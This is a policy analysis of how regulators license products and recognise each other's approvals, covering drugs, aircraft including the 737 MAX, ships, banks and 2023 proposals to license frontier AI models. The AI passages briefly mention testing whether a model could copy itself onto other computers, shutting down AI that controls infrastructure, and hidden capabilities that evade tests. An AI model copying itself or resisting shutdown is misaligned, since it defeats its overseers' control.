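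The cost of regulation is harder to separate from other construction costs for nuclear plants. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of American plants and found that "soft" factors, such as supervising labour, contributed over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this increase. Some soft costs may come from regulation, for example when a rule changes during construction and workers have to redo a wall. Even so, the full rise in reactor prices is a poor estimate of what licensing costs.

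### Why regulators delay

Carpenter also developed a mathematical theory of how agencies learn. In it, evidence about a product accumulates while the regulator waits, and the regulator has to choose when to stop waiting. While it waits, it can still approve or reject the product, but approval is hard to reverse because withdrawing a product is slow and amounts to admitting a mistake. A sensible regulator therefore requires stronger evidence than it would if approval were easy to reverse.

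The second part of the theory concerns blame. People injured by an approved drug can often be identified, and they appear in newspapers and at hearings. Patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner usually do not know it. A simple calculation shows the effect of this. Let p be the probability that a product is dangerous, V the cost of approving a dangerous one and D the cost of refusing a safe one. Approval is worthwhile if pV is less than (1 − p)D, or

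p < D/(V + D)

If approving a dangerous product is nine times as harmful to society as keeping a safe one off the market, the regulator should approve any product with less than a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. But if blame makes the first mistake feel 99 times as bad as the second to officials, they will insist that the chance be less than 1 per cent.

Seidman's account of the FDA fits this theory. Alexander Schmidt, its commissioner in the 1970s, said that there had been too many hearings criticising approvals to count, but that he could not find one investigating a failure to approve a drug. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Several staff members blamed this on one official who could block them and distrusted whatever the drug companies told him.

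The pattern can change if somebody publicises the delay. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the US and named some that American patients lacked. The FDA had begun to remove bottlenecks in 1970, and in 1974 Wardell told a Senate hearing that it had improved markedly. Political pressure can also push the FDA towards approval. Drug companies are in constant contact with it about their applications, and consumer advocates thought this made it too willing to approve them.

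### How far the findings apply to AI

Peltzman's calculation works only if buyers can judge a product by using it. Customers can often tell whether an AI model writes good software, so a licence that tested usefulness might bring little benefit. But AI licensing proposals mainly concern danger to other people, which a satisfied customer may never notice. Peltzman called his analysis inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, and unusually harmful cases would be the main reason to license frontier models.

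The estimates for user fees depend on the fact that a drug can be taken off the market. Vioxx stopped causing new heart attacks some time after patients stopped taking it. Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, so approving their release early could do far more harm than these studies suggest. Carpenter's point about reversibility also gives a regulator more reason to wait before allowing publication than before allowing access through a website.

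Delay may also be more expensive for AI developers than for drug or device makers. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which assessment time discourages development by using up patent life. In that model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13 per cent. AI developers depend less on patents, but they replace their products quickly. If an AI model would have earned money for 18 months, a 7.2-month delay removes 40 per cent of that period.

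Stern's finding probably applies to AI better than most, since any new regulator will have to work out what evidence to ask for. Carpenter's findings about deadlines and blame probably do too, because they concern how officials behave. The reactor figures are the least useful guide because a developer can copy an approved model almost for free, whereas a utility has to build every plant on site.

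### A second regulator

The costs of review increase when a developer needs approval in more than one country. These figures are illustrative, and real AI tests may perform much worse. State A tests 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. Its test correctly flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. State A therefore refuses 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, and approves the other 865, of which 10 are dangerous.

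State B must decide whether to test those 865 again:

| What B does | Dangerous models admitted | Safe models admitted | Further safe models refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts A's licences | 10 | 855 | 0 |
| Uses an independent test of equal quality | 2 | about 769 | about 86 |
| Uses a test that is independent for half the models and repeats A's answer for the rest | 6 | about 812 | about 43 |
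| Uses a test that repeats all A's errors | 10 | 855 | 0 |

A refused about 2.4 safe models for every dangerous one it caught. B, testing independently, refuses almost 11 safe models for every dangerous one it catches, because few dangerous models are left to find. The second test is therefore worthwhile only if admitting a dangerous model is at least 11 times as bad as refusing a safe one, and B also has to pay for the review. That condition is easy to meet if the danger is a biological weapon. But the second test is worth less the more its errors overlap with A's, and if it repeats all of them, B pays for a full review and ends up with the same list of models.

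An independent check must also be able to tell dangerous models from safe ones. A coin toss is independent, but it would stop 5 of the 10 dangerous models and refuse about 428 safe ones. The expert panels that chose which drugs Illinois and California would pay for may have had a similar problem. Peltzman found that the panels were no more likely to list drugs introduced after 1962, which had passed the FDA's test of effectiveness, than older drugs. He thought that either ineffective drugs were rare or experts could not reliably identify them.

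B does worst if its test misses the same dangerous models as A's but wrongly rejects different safe ones. B would then refuse about 86 more safe models and still admit all 10 dangerous ones. This could easily happen with AI, for instance if neither regulator knows how to draw out a hidden capability but each has its own strict rules on something else.

B should therefore find out how A tested a model before deciding whether to test it again. If B would use the same methods on the same evidence from the developer, it loses little by accepting A's results and can spend its money on different tests, run by people who did not work on the first ones.

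## How states came to accept each other's licences, 1944 to 2021

For decades, governments have relied on each other's licences almost completely for visiting aircraft and hardly at all for nuclear plants. Between these extremes, host states do varying amounts of their own checking. Some arrangements have lasted for generations, others never started, and a few failed badly, most visibly when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

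### Visiting aircraft

In December 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, the treaty that still governs civil aviation. An airliner on a long route could not wait for an inspection in every country it crossed, so the drafters made each aircraft the responsibility of the state where it is registered. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper that South Africa presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, quotes the rule in Article 33. Other states must recognise the registering state's certificates of airworthiness and crew licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the minimum standards set under the Convention. ICAO later added a similar rule for airlines' certificates.

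A dispute over the DC-10 shows how little freedom Article 33 leaves the host state. In May 1979 a DC-10 lost an engine and crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. The FAA suspended the design's type certificate and barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace. European authorities examined the aircraft and let their airlines fly it again after about two weeks, but the FAA kept its ban until July. British Caledonian and other airlines sued. In 1981 a US appeals court held that the ban on foreign aircraft had breached Article 33, because the FAA had acted on doubts about the design without finding that the foreign states' requirements fell below the minimum standards.

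For a long time nobody systematically checked whether states met those standards. The FAA began to assess foreign aviation authorities in 1992, ICAO made audits of its members compulsory in 1999, and the EU published its first list of banned airlines in 2006. Under Article 33, states still accept each other's certificates automatically, but they now have evidence about the regulators that issue them.

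The article does not specify who approves a design. When a Canadian airline buys an American aircraft, it registers the aircraft in Canada, which issues its own certificate of airworthiness. Separate agreements between the two countries determine how far Canada relies on the FAA's approval of the design, and these agreements mattered in the 737 MAX case.

### Ships and flags of convenience

Ships are certified in a similar way. The state whose flag a ship flies issues its safety certificates, and ports elsewhere accept them. But a shipowner can usually choose the flag. American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, and Liberia opened a register to foreign owners in the late 1940s. Critics call these "flags of convenience", because owners choose them for low taxes, low wages or light supervision. A 1958 treaty called for a "genuine link" between ship and state but did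 not define the term.

A country earns a fee from each ship it registers, while other countries suffer much of the harm if the ship is unsafe. In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil.

Fourteen European maritime authorities responded with the Paris Memorandum, which took effect in July 1982. Under this system, called *port-state control*, an inspector boards a foreign ship and checks its certificates. If there are clear grounds to doubt them, the inspector examines the ship itself and can detain it until the owner repairs it. Each authority agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. The authorities share their results so they can avoid inspecting a good ship at every stop.

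They also use the results to rank flags. Under the formula they have used for many years, a flag goes on a black list if the number of detentions over three years exceeds

u = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Here N is the number of inspections, 7 per cent is the detention rate that the authorities treat as normal, and the last term allows for chance. A flag with 100 inspections crosses the limit at 12 detentions, or 12 per cent. A flag with 1,000 inspections crosses it at 84, or 8.4 per cent, because chance affects the rate less in a larger sample. Ships from badly ranked flags face more inspections, and a port can ban a ship after repeated detentions.

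This gives owners a reason to avoid a lax register. Liberia has since spent years on the white list of the best-performing flags, so a register open to foreigners need not be lax. But a port inspection is short, and flag states delegate most of the thorough surveys to classification societies, private bodies that the shipowner pays. The tanker Erika had valid certificates from one of these societies when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999.

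### Goods and banks in the European Union

Cassis de Dijon is a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25 per cent, so the importer Rewe could not sell it in Germany. The German government argued that weak liqueurs might accustom people to drinking and could unfairly undercut stronger ones. In February 1979 the European Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It held that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state should in principle be admitted to the others. A host state could still restrict a product on grounds such as public health or consumer protection, but it had to justify the restriction. The court found that a label stating the alcohol content would protect German drinkers well enough.

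After the judgment, the host state had to show why its rules were necessary, instead of the exporter having to show that its product met them. This works for liqueur because the stakes are low. For riskier goods, such as machinery and medical devices, the EU instead wrote common safety requirements and let approved private bodies in any member state certify products for the whole market. This meant that a failure by one body could affect every member state. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although a German certification body had approved its quality system.

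The EU applied a similar idea to banks from January 1993. A bank licensed in one member state can open branches or take customers throughout the EU after giving notice. This right is called a *passport*. The home state supervises the bank's solvency, and common rules set a minimum level of capital. Iceland joined the arrangement in 1994 through the European Economic Area.

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, used its passport to offer online savings accounts called Icesave to more than 300,000 people in Britain and over 100,000 in the Netherlands. When it collapsed in October 2008, Iceland's deposit guarantee fund had far too little money to repay them. The British and Dutch governments compensated their savers and asked Iceland to reimburse them, but in 2013 the EFTA Court ruled that Iceland had not broken the rules on deposit guarantees. Both governments eventually recovered their money from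 the bank's remaining assets, but they had carried the risk for a bank that Iceland supervised. The EU kept the passport but tightened the common rules, and since 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area.

Firms from outside the EU depend on *equivalence* decisions, which the European Commission can make and withdraw on its own, so good regulation at home does not guarantee them access. In December 2017 the Commission declared Swiss stock exchanges equivalent for one year. It extended the decision by six months, then let it lapse on 30 June 2019 because talks on a wider treaty between Switzerland and the EU had stalled, although Swiss exchange rules had not become weaker. Switzerland retaliated by banning EU exchanges from trading most Swiss shares, and the trading moved to Zurich.

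### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The EU and the United States tried a more limited form of recognition, and finished negotiating it on 20 June 1997 (FDA, 1998). The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) has six annexes, covering telecommunication equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational craft, medicine factories and medical devices. Each side kept its own rules, but a laboratory in Ohio could test a radio against European rules and European authorities would accept the result. The preamble required recognition to give as much assurance as each side's own procedures.

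The annexes on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility worked. The American telecommunications regulator was already handing certification to private bodies, so it gave up little by accepting European ones. The electrical safety annex failed because the US agency for workplace safety insisted on approving European laboratories itself, under its usual procedure, which the Europeans thought defeated the annex's purpose. American manufacturers also had little to gain from the annex, because EU law already let them declare most electrical goods compliant themselves.

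The annex on medicines would have let the FDA rely on European authorities' reports of their factory inspections. The FDA first had three years to decide whether each country's inspectorate was equivalent to its own, but the period ended in 2001 without the annex coming into operation. The FDA would have had to assess 15 inspectorates with limited staff, and it risked being blamed if one of them missed a contaminated drug. The annex on medical devices was little used.

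The agreement between the European Community and Canada (1998) had a similar annex on medicine factories, with a trial period to build confidence and a system for alerting each other to dangerous products. That one came into operation in 2003. Canada's regulator was much smaller than the FDA and had more to gain from Europe's inspectors. This probably explains the difference better than the wording does, because the American annex had a trial period too.

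Economists have found that such agreements increase trade between the members. *Trade Effects of Regional Standards Liberalization* (Baller, 2007) found that mutual recognition made a country more likely to export a product to its partner and increased the amount it sold. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008) found that countries outside an agreement generally did not lose from mutual recognition unless the agreement had restrictive rules of origin, which reserve its benefits for goods made in the member states. With such rules, members traded more with each other and bought less from everyone else. Common standards were harder on poorer outsiders, whose firms may struggle to meet them. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because governments are more likely to sign agreements with countries they already trade with.

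### Medicines after the first failure

The FDA and the EU tried again to recognise each other's factory inspections. Congress had given the FDA clear authority in 2012 to rely on foreign inspections, and both regulators wanted to send more of their own inspectors to India and China, where companies now made many drug ingredients. From 2014 FDA staff watched European inspectorates audit one another, and in March 2017 the two sides agreed a new annex. The FDA accepted the inspectorates of eight EU countries that November and added the rest in batches, reaching all 28 in July 2019. Each side kept the right to inspect a factory itself.

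In the second attempt, part of the agreement could take effect before the slowest member was ready. The FDA could also see how the European inspectors worked, which gave it better evidence than a comparison of statutes.

A regulator that accepts another country's factory inspection must still decide the main question, whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, a company applies to several regulators at about the same time for approval of a cancer drug. The regulators discuss the application and share their analyses, but each makes its own decision. In the first case, the United States, Canada and Australia approved a two-drug combination for womb cancer on the same day in September 2019.

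In January 2021, after leaving the EU's system, Britain began using a shortened procedure for drugs that the EU had approved. Since January 2024 it has also relied on approvals from the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Singapore. The regulator aims to decide straightforward cases within 60 days and others within 110. It can still refuse a drug, so Britain validates foreign approvals rather than accepting them automatically.

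Two regulators can each review the same trial data in full and reach different decisions. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it removed a protein from the brain, though it was unclear whether patients benefited. That December, the European regulator's experts recommended refusing it. A country that automatically followed the FDA would have had to accept the FDA's more lenient view of the evidence.

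### Why nuclear regulators still issue their own licences

Nuclear regulators share a great deal of technical work, but each country decides for itself whether to license a plant. In 2006 several regulators set up a programme to compare their reviews of new reactor designs, and in 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly told the makers of the EPR reactor to improve its control systems. Canada and the United States have reviewed parts of small reactor designs together since 2019.

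One reason is that a reactor stays where it is built, so if something goes wrong, the host state has to evacuate people and look after the site for decades. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety places responsibility for safety on the state where the plant stands. Part of the assessment is also local, because earthquakes, flooding and cooling water differ from site to site. A utility builds few reactors, so recognition saves less than it does for thousands of aircraft or drug batches.

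But separate licences are expensive. EDF, the French company building two EPR reactors at Hinkley Point in England, said in 2024 that British rules had required 7,000 changes to the design. EDF was explaining its own delays, so the figure is weak evidence of what the changes were worth or how many were avoidable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA issued an amended type certificate for the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the new model's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

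MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. FAA (2022) lists this among the safety issues, along with MCAS's ability to reset and activate again, and how far it could move the tail surface that controls the nose. Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. According to the committee, no rule required Boeing to give the FAA the simulator result.

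#### Validation abroad

Other countries reviewed the FAA's certification of an aircraft before accepting it. The House of Commons of Canada's *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents* (2021) explains that Transport Canada, as the validating authority, reviews the home regulator's decisions and must make sure the aircraft meets Canadian standards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did the same under a 2008 agreement with the United States, which, according to GAO, allows the two agencies to streamline their checks of each other's approvals.

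A shortened review depends on the reviewer knowing which parts of a design are riskiest. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that nobody had adequately pointed out to the agency that MCAS was new or critical. EASA had kept the right to examine the riskiest parts of the design, but that right was of little use because the agency did not know MCAS was one of them.

#### Two crashes

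On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the system. The crew did not record that step in the maintenance log.

Some people blamed Lion Air, which the EU had banned from 2007 to 2016 and whose maintenance records for the sensor were unreliable. But the captain of the crashed flight had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and a second crash, at another airline, made it much harder to treat the first as a local problem.

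On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on how to respond, but the order did not name MCAS. The FAA and Transport Canada continued to increase their reliance on each other. On 19 November, three weeks after the crash, they signed a plan whose stated goal was "reduced or no further technical review", according to the New Democratic Party's supplementary opinion, published with the Canadian House of Commons report. In February 2019 an internal FAA review found that MCAS complied with the regulations, but the agency never completed the review.

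On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. As in the earlier crash, a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. All 157 people on board died, which brought the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

#### Who grounded the aircraft first

The home regulator was among the last to act:

- On 11 March China grounded the 737 MAX, and Indonesia did so the same day. The FAA told other authorities that it had no data on which to draw conclusions, and let the aircraft keep flying.
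- On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Oman, Britain, Ireland, France and Germany acted, and EASA then suspended flights across the EU. At 6:10 that evening, the FAA announced that it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, and that no other authority had supplied data to justify it.
- On 13 March Canada grounded the aircraft. The FAA followed at 3 p.m., citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

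The other authorities had no secret evidence. They were willing to act on the coincidence of two similar crashes, and a rough calculation suggests that this was reasonable. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Suppose the 737 MAX had made 500,000 flights by then. At the higher of these rates, one would expect 0.2 crashes, and the chance of two or more would be

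1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 per cent. This does not prove a design fault, since somebody watching dozens of aircraft types will occasionally see such a coincidence. But a temporary grounding costs far less than another crash, so a regulator did not need proof.

Several states closed their airspace to foreign 737 MAXs too, a step the American court had found unlawful in the DC-10 case. That judgment did not bind other countries, and another part of the Convention allows temporary restrictions on flying for public safety. In practice, few governments would let a suspect aircraft fly over their territory because of a dispute about which article applies.

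#### What the investigations found about delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, under an independent chair. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing's own unit of designees. The reviewers did not think delegation was unsafe in itself, provided the FAA oversaw it adequately. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Its Boeing office was short of experienced engineers, and there were signs of undue pressure on the designees.

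They also found that Boeing had changed MCAS during development without updating all the certification documents. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds, where it became much more aggressive. Information about it was scattered among documents and groups of officials. The rule for amended certificates made this worse by letting the FAA assess the changed parts without analysing how they interacted with the whole aircraft.

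The House committee's staff were harsher, concluding that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. They described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. In 2016, a designee had raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation but had not passed them to the FAA. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

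The committee's partisan report and the technical review commissioned by the FAA agree on the central point that the FAA had certified a system it did not understand, although the first might be expected to be too severe and the second too gentle. Foreign regulators who relied on the FAA's judgment were therefore relying largely on Boeing's.

#### Separate reviews before the return to service

*Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (AIN, 2019) reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in September 2019 that other authorities would very likely want a second opinion on the FAA's decisions. EASA spent over 20 months on its own review of the 737 MAX. It examined the whole flight control system, not just MCAS, flew its own tests and put European crews in simulators. It found that a fault in one bundle of wires could also drive the nose down, a risk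 that the original certification should have eliminated, and that the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings overloaded pilots.

Canada also set its own conditions. A Transport Canada official told a parliamentary committee that the restriction would stay until the department was satisfied about pilot workload, flight control design and minimum training (openparliament.ca).

The FAA cleared the modified Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020. Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return* (2021) reports that Brazil and Canada also did so before the EU's agency, EASA, which followed on 27 January 2021. Britain had left EASA by then and had to decide separately. China cleared the aircraft in December 2021.

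Despite its independent review, EASA required the same modifications to the aircraft as the FAA, according to AVweb's *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service*, although it added some operating limits and obtained Boeing's agreement to improve the sensor system later. This overlap doesn't necessarily mean the separate reviews were redundant. The regulators exchanged findings throughout, so the final list of changes reflects all of their work, and the FAA might have settled for less if nobody else had been checking. The reviews can't show what a fuller examination in 2017 would have caught, because by 2019 everyone knew which system to examine.

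The 2008 agreement stayed in force, but recognition weakened. AJOT's *Europe pledges full scrutiny of U.S. jets as Max signoff nears* reports that EASA decided to take a more active part in certifying American, Canadian and Brazilian designs. The Canadian committee recommended additional technical assessment of FAA-certified aircraft.

### When recognition lasted and when it broke

Recognition has lasted where the host state could easily check the home regulator's work. Port inspectors examine a sample of ships, and FDA staff watched European inspectors at work. Neither check repeats the full procedure, but both can reveal that a foreign certificate is less reliable than it should be. The 737 MAX validation had no similar check for what Boeing had left out. A host regulator could have reviewed some randomly chosen parts of the design as well as those Boeing described as new.

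It also matters who suffers when the home regulator makes a mistake. Americans fly on Boeing aircraft too, which gave the FAA a strong reason to be careful, although it still made mistakes. Liberia had much less to lose from an oil spill in Brittany, and Iceland had much less to lose when British savers lost money. In such cases, recognition needed either a penalty for the lax state or a common supervisor. An AI developer's home state would probably fall between these cases, because a dangerous model would threaten its own people but most of the customers might live abroad.

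Common minimum standards help, but a system can meet them and still be unsafe. The FAA's internal review found no breach of the rules in a system that had already contributed to one crash. The standards for ships and aircraft also drew on long experience with accidents, which states would not have when they began recognising licences for a newer technology.

The power to suspend a foreign approval at short notice limited the damage. Dozens of countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, without first having to prove a design fault. A host state that gives up this power has to rely on the home regulator to admit its own mistake quickly.

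Finally, both sides need to gain something. The electrical safety annex offered American manufacturers almost nothing, and the first medicines annex gave the FDA years of extra work before any benefit. The second medicines annex succeeded once both regulators needed their inspectors elsewhere. Even a sound arrangement can end for unrelated reasons, as happened with the Swiss exchanges, so a treaty with a notice period protects companies better than a decision that one side can let lapse.

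## The first proposals to license AI development, 2023

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve some algorithms before sale, as the FDA approves drugs. Few legislators took up the idea until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In September 2023 two senators published a plan for compulsory licences.

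### Testimony in Congress

At a Senate hearing on defence in April 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime, mainly for reasons of national security. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as saying that the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing the most capable models "around the world, including to our competitors". He also wanted guarantees of security before anyone deployed such a model.

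On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. According to The Washington Times (2023), he suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. When a senator asked for specifics, he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers.

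Altman said the amount of computing used in training would be the easiest threshold, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help create a new biological agent. He did not want the rules to hold back small companies or open-source developers. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he also thought "something global" would be necessary. Researchers addressed this need in an international proposal that August.

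At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for an FDA-style safety review before widespread deployment, and for an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for specific risky uses of AI, which would not have required a licence to build a model.

### Microsoft's licensed data centres

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published *Governing AI* on 25 May. Under its plan, the developer of a highly capable model would notify a regulator before a large training run, assess the risks, and have its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. The developer could then run the model only in a licensed data centre. The centre's owner would have to protect it against intruders and be able to shut down any AI that controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

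Licensing data centres would help a regulator enforce the other licences. A building with tens of thousands of specialised chips is much harder to hide than a training run, and the owner usually knows who is renting the chips. However, Microsoft was one of the few companies that already owned such buildings, so it could expect to benefit if the licence kept smaller rivals out.

### Licensing development or deployment

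*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, had 24 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all contributors endorsed every claim. The paper distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles drug approval, since the developer must show that it has met safety standards before offering the model widely.

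The paper's case for licensing development rests partly on the danger that a model could be stolen, leaked or used internally before release. Developers also pay outside workers to test new models, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. And a company might never release a model, but use it to invent things and sell only the inventions, so it would never need a deployment licence.

To get a development licence, a company might have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The United States has precedents for regulating at the development stage. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

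A regulator deciding whether a training run may start has no finished model to test. It can examine the company's security, staff and plans, so a development licence mostly shows that the company is fit to do the work. Only a later review can show whether the model is dangerous. Development licences would also burden experiments that never lead to a product, including research on making models safer. The paper recognises this as a serious drawback.

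The two licences would also work differently across borders. A host state could refuse to let a foreign company deploy a model on its territory, but it would usually have no authority over the training run. It would have to rely on the home state to protect the model from theft during training.

Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about licensing than Altman. They thought it was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023. The less drastic option was an authority that could investigate developers and fine them for breaking safety standards. The paper left the procedure for granting a licence to later work, which appeared in 2024 and 2025.

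### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for legislation. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as an example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would have to register information about their models and meet four conditions:

- a programme for managing risks;
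- testing before deployment;
- controls on the data they use;
- reporting of harmful incidents.

The body would have had the power to audit applicants, and its staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules. The outline would also have let people sue AI companies for harm and would have restricted exports of advanced AI to hostile countries.

All four conditions concern the company's procedures, so the licence resembles a bank charter more than a drug approval. The outline left open whether the body could refuse a model if the company had tested it properly and the results were alarming. A bill would have had to settle this, but Congress did not enact the framework.

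### A registry instead of a licence

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments should first find out who was building large models and what those models were. Officials knew only what the companies chose to tell them. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, had also contributed to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which recommended registration as one part of regulation.

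Under the registry proposal, developers would have to describe the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of any model near or slightly above GPT-4's level. The descriptions would be confidential, and the developer would keep the weights and the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

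A government with such a registry could enforce export controls and weapons laws more easily, and its officials would gain expertise. It could also remove a developer from the registry for deceptive or inadequate disclosure, which would make the developer's model unlawful to use. But it could not refuse to register a model because it was dangerous. A developer that truthfully reported that its model could help design a pathogen would have met the registry's requirements, although other laws might still apply. Hadfield and colleagues accepted this limit for the time being and described registration as a foundation for licensing later.

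Officials could turn a registry into something close to a licensing system by repeatedly rejecting a disclosure as inadequate, as Frances Kelsey did with the thalidomide application. To prevent this, a statute would need to specify what a complete filing contains and when the developer may go ahead.

*AI Model Registries*, a 2024 follow-up that Hadfield co-wrote with McKernon, Glasser and others, proposes that developers report before public deployment. That would not cover the period before release, when a model may be stolen. A registry would also probably miss a company that used an unregistered model only internally, because the company would have no customers to ask for proof of registration.

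### Would a licence protect incumbents?

In the week of Altman's testimony, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity argued against licensing in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*. It said that OpenAI, with billions of dollars behind it, could afford compliance costs that would deter a start-up, and that small companies would have a reason to stay below whatever size triggered the licence. The group thought this would help China catch up, whereas Matheny wanted licences partly to keep foreign competitors from obtaining American models.

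The group is right that many of the costs are fixed. A company needs much the same lawyers, protection against theft and tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Delay is also harder on a newcomer, because an established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits for a decision, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell.

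How much this matters depends on the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a licence costs $10 million regardless of the company's size, and that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. These figures cover only the final training run, not staff or failed experiments. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Operations in the training run | Cost of the run | Increase from a $10 million licence |
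|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 (about GPT-4) | $28 million | 36% |
| 10^26 | $139 million | 7% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 0.7% |

A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore exempt universities and most start-ups, and the companies above it could afford the licence. A threshold near GPT-4's level would be a much heavier burden on a company that had only just reached it. The burden grows as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million after four years, and the same licence would add 29 per cent to that cost. Legislators could raise the threshold to compensate, but that would exempt models as dangerous as those that had previously needed a licence.

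Americans for Prosperity is also right about companies close to the threshold. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could avoid both the $10 million and the wait by using 10 per cent less computing. Many would probably do so. In France, where several labour rules begin at 50 employees, economists have found unusually many firms with 49. Distillation would be another way to stay below the threshold, depending on how the law counts computing.

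One way to reduce this incentive is to phase in the duties. Anderljung and colleagues, who acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents, suggested subsidies for smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the rules should cover large developers rather than particular models. The law could, for example, identify these developers by their annual spending on AI research. A start-up could then train one large model without becoming subject to the full rules, even if that model turned out to be dangerous.

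In the studies of medical devices, smaller firms gained from deregulation, which supports the objection. But pioneers faced a longer wait, which suggests that an AI licence could also hold back the leading developer and help its competitors.

Altman later changed his position. In his Senate testimony of May 2025, which Fortune (2025) describes as "worlds away" from that of 2023, he opposed making companies obtain government approval before releasing a model. This is weak evidence against the idea that licensing would plainly have favoured OpenAI, because the new administration's hostility to AI regulation gave him an obvious reason to adapt.

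### Open weights, capture and feasibility

Developers who publish their weights would have more trouble with a licence than other small companies. A licence might require them to check every user's identity, monitor what people do with a model and be able to withdraw it later, and they can do none of these. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in July 2023 that a model is a general-purpose tool, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A strict safety rule would then prevent publication and leave the most powerful models to a few companies and governments.

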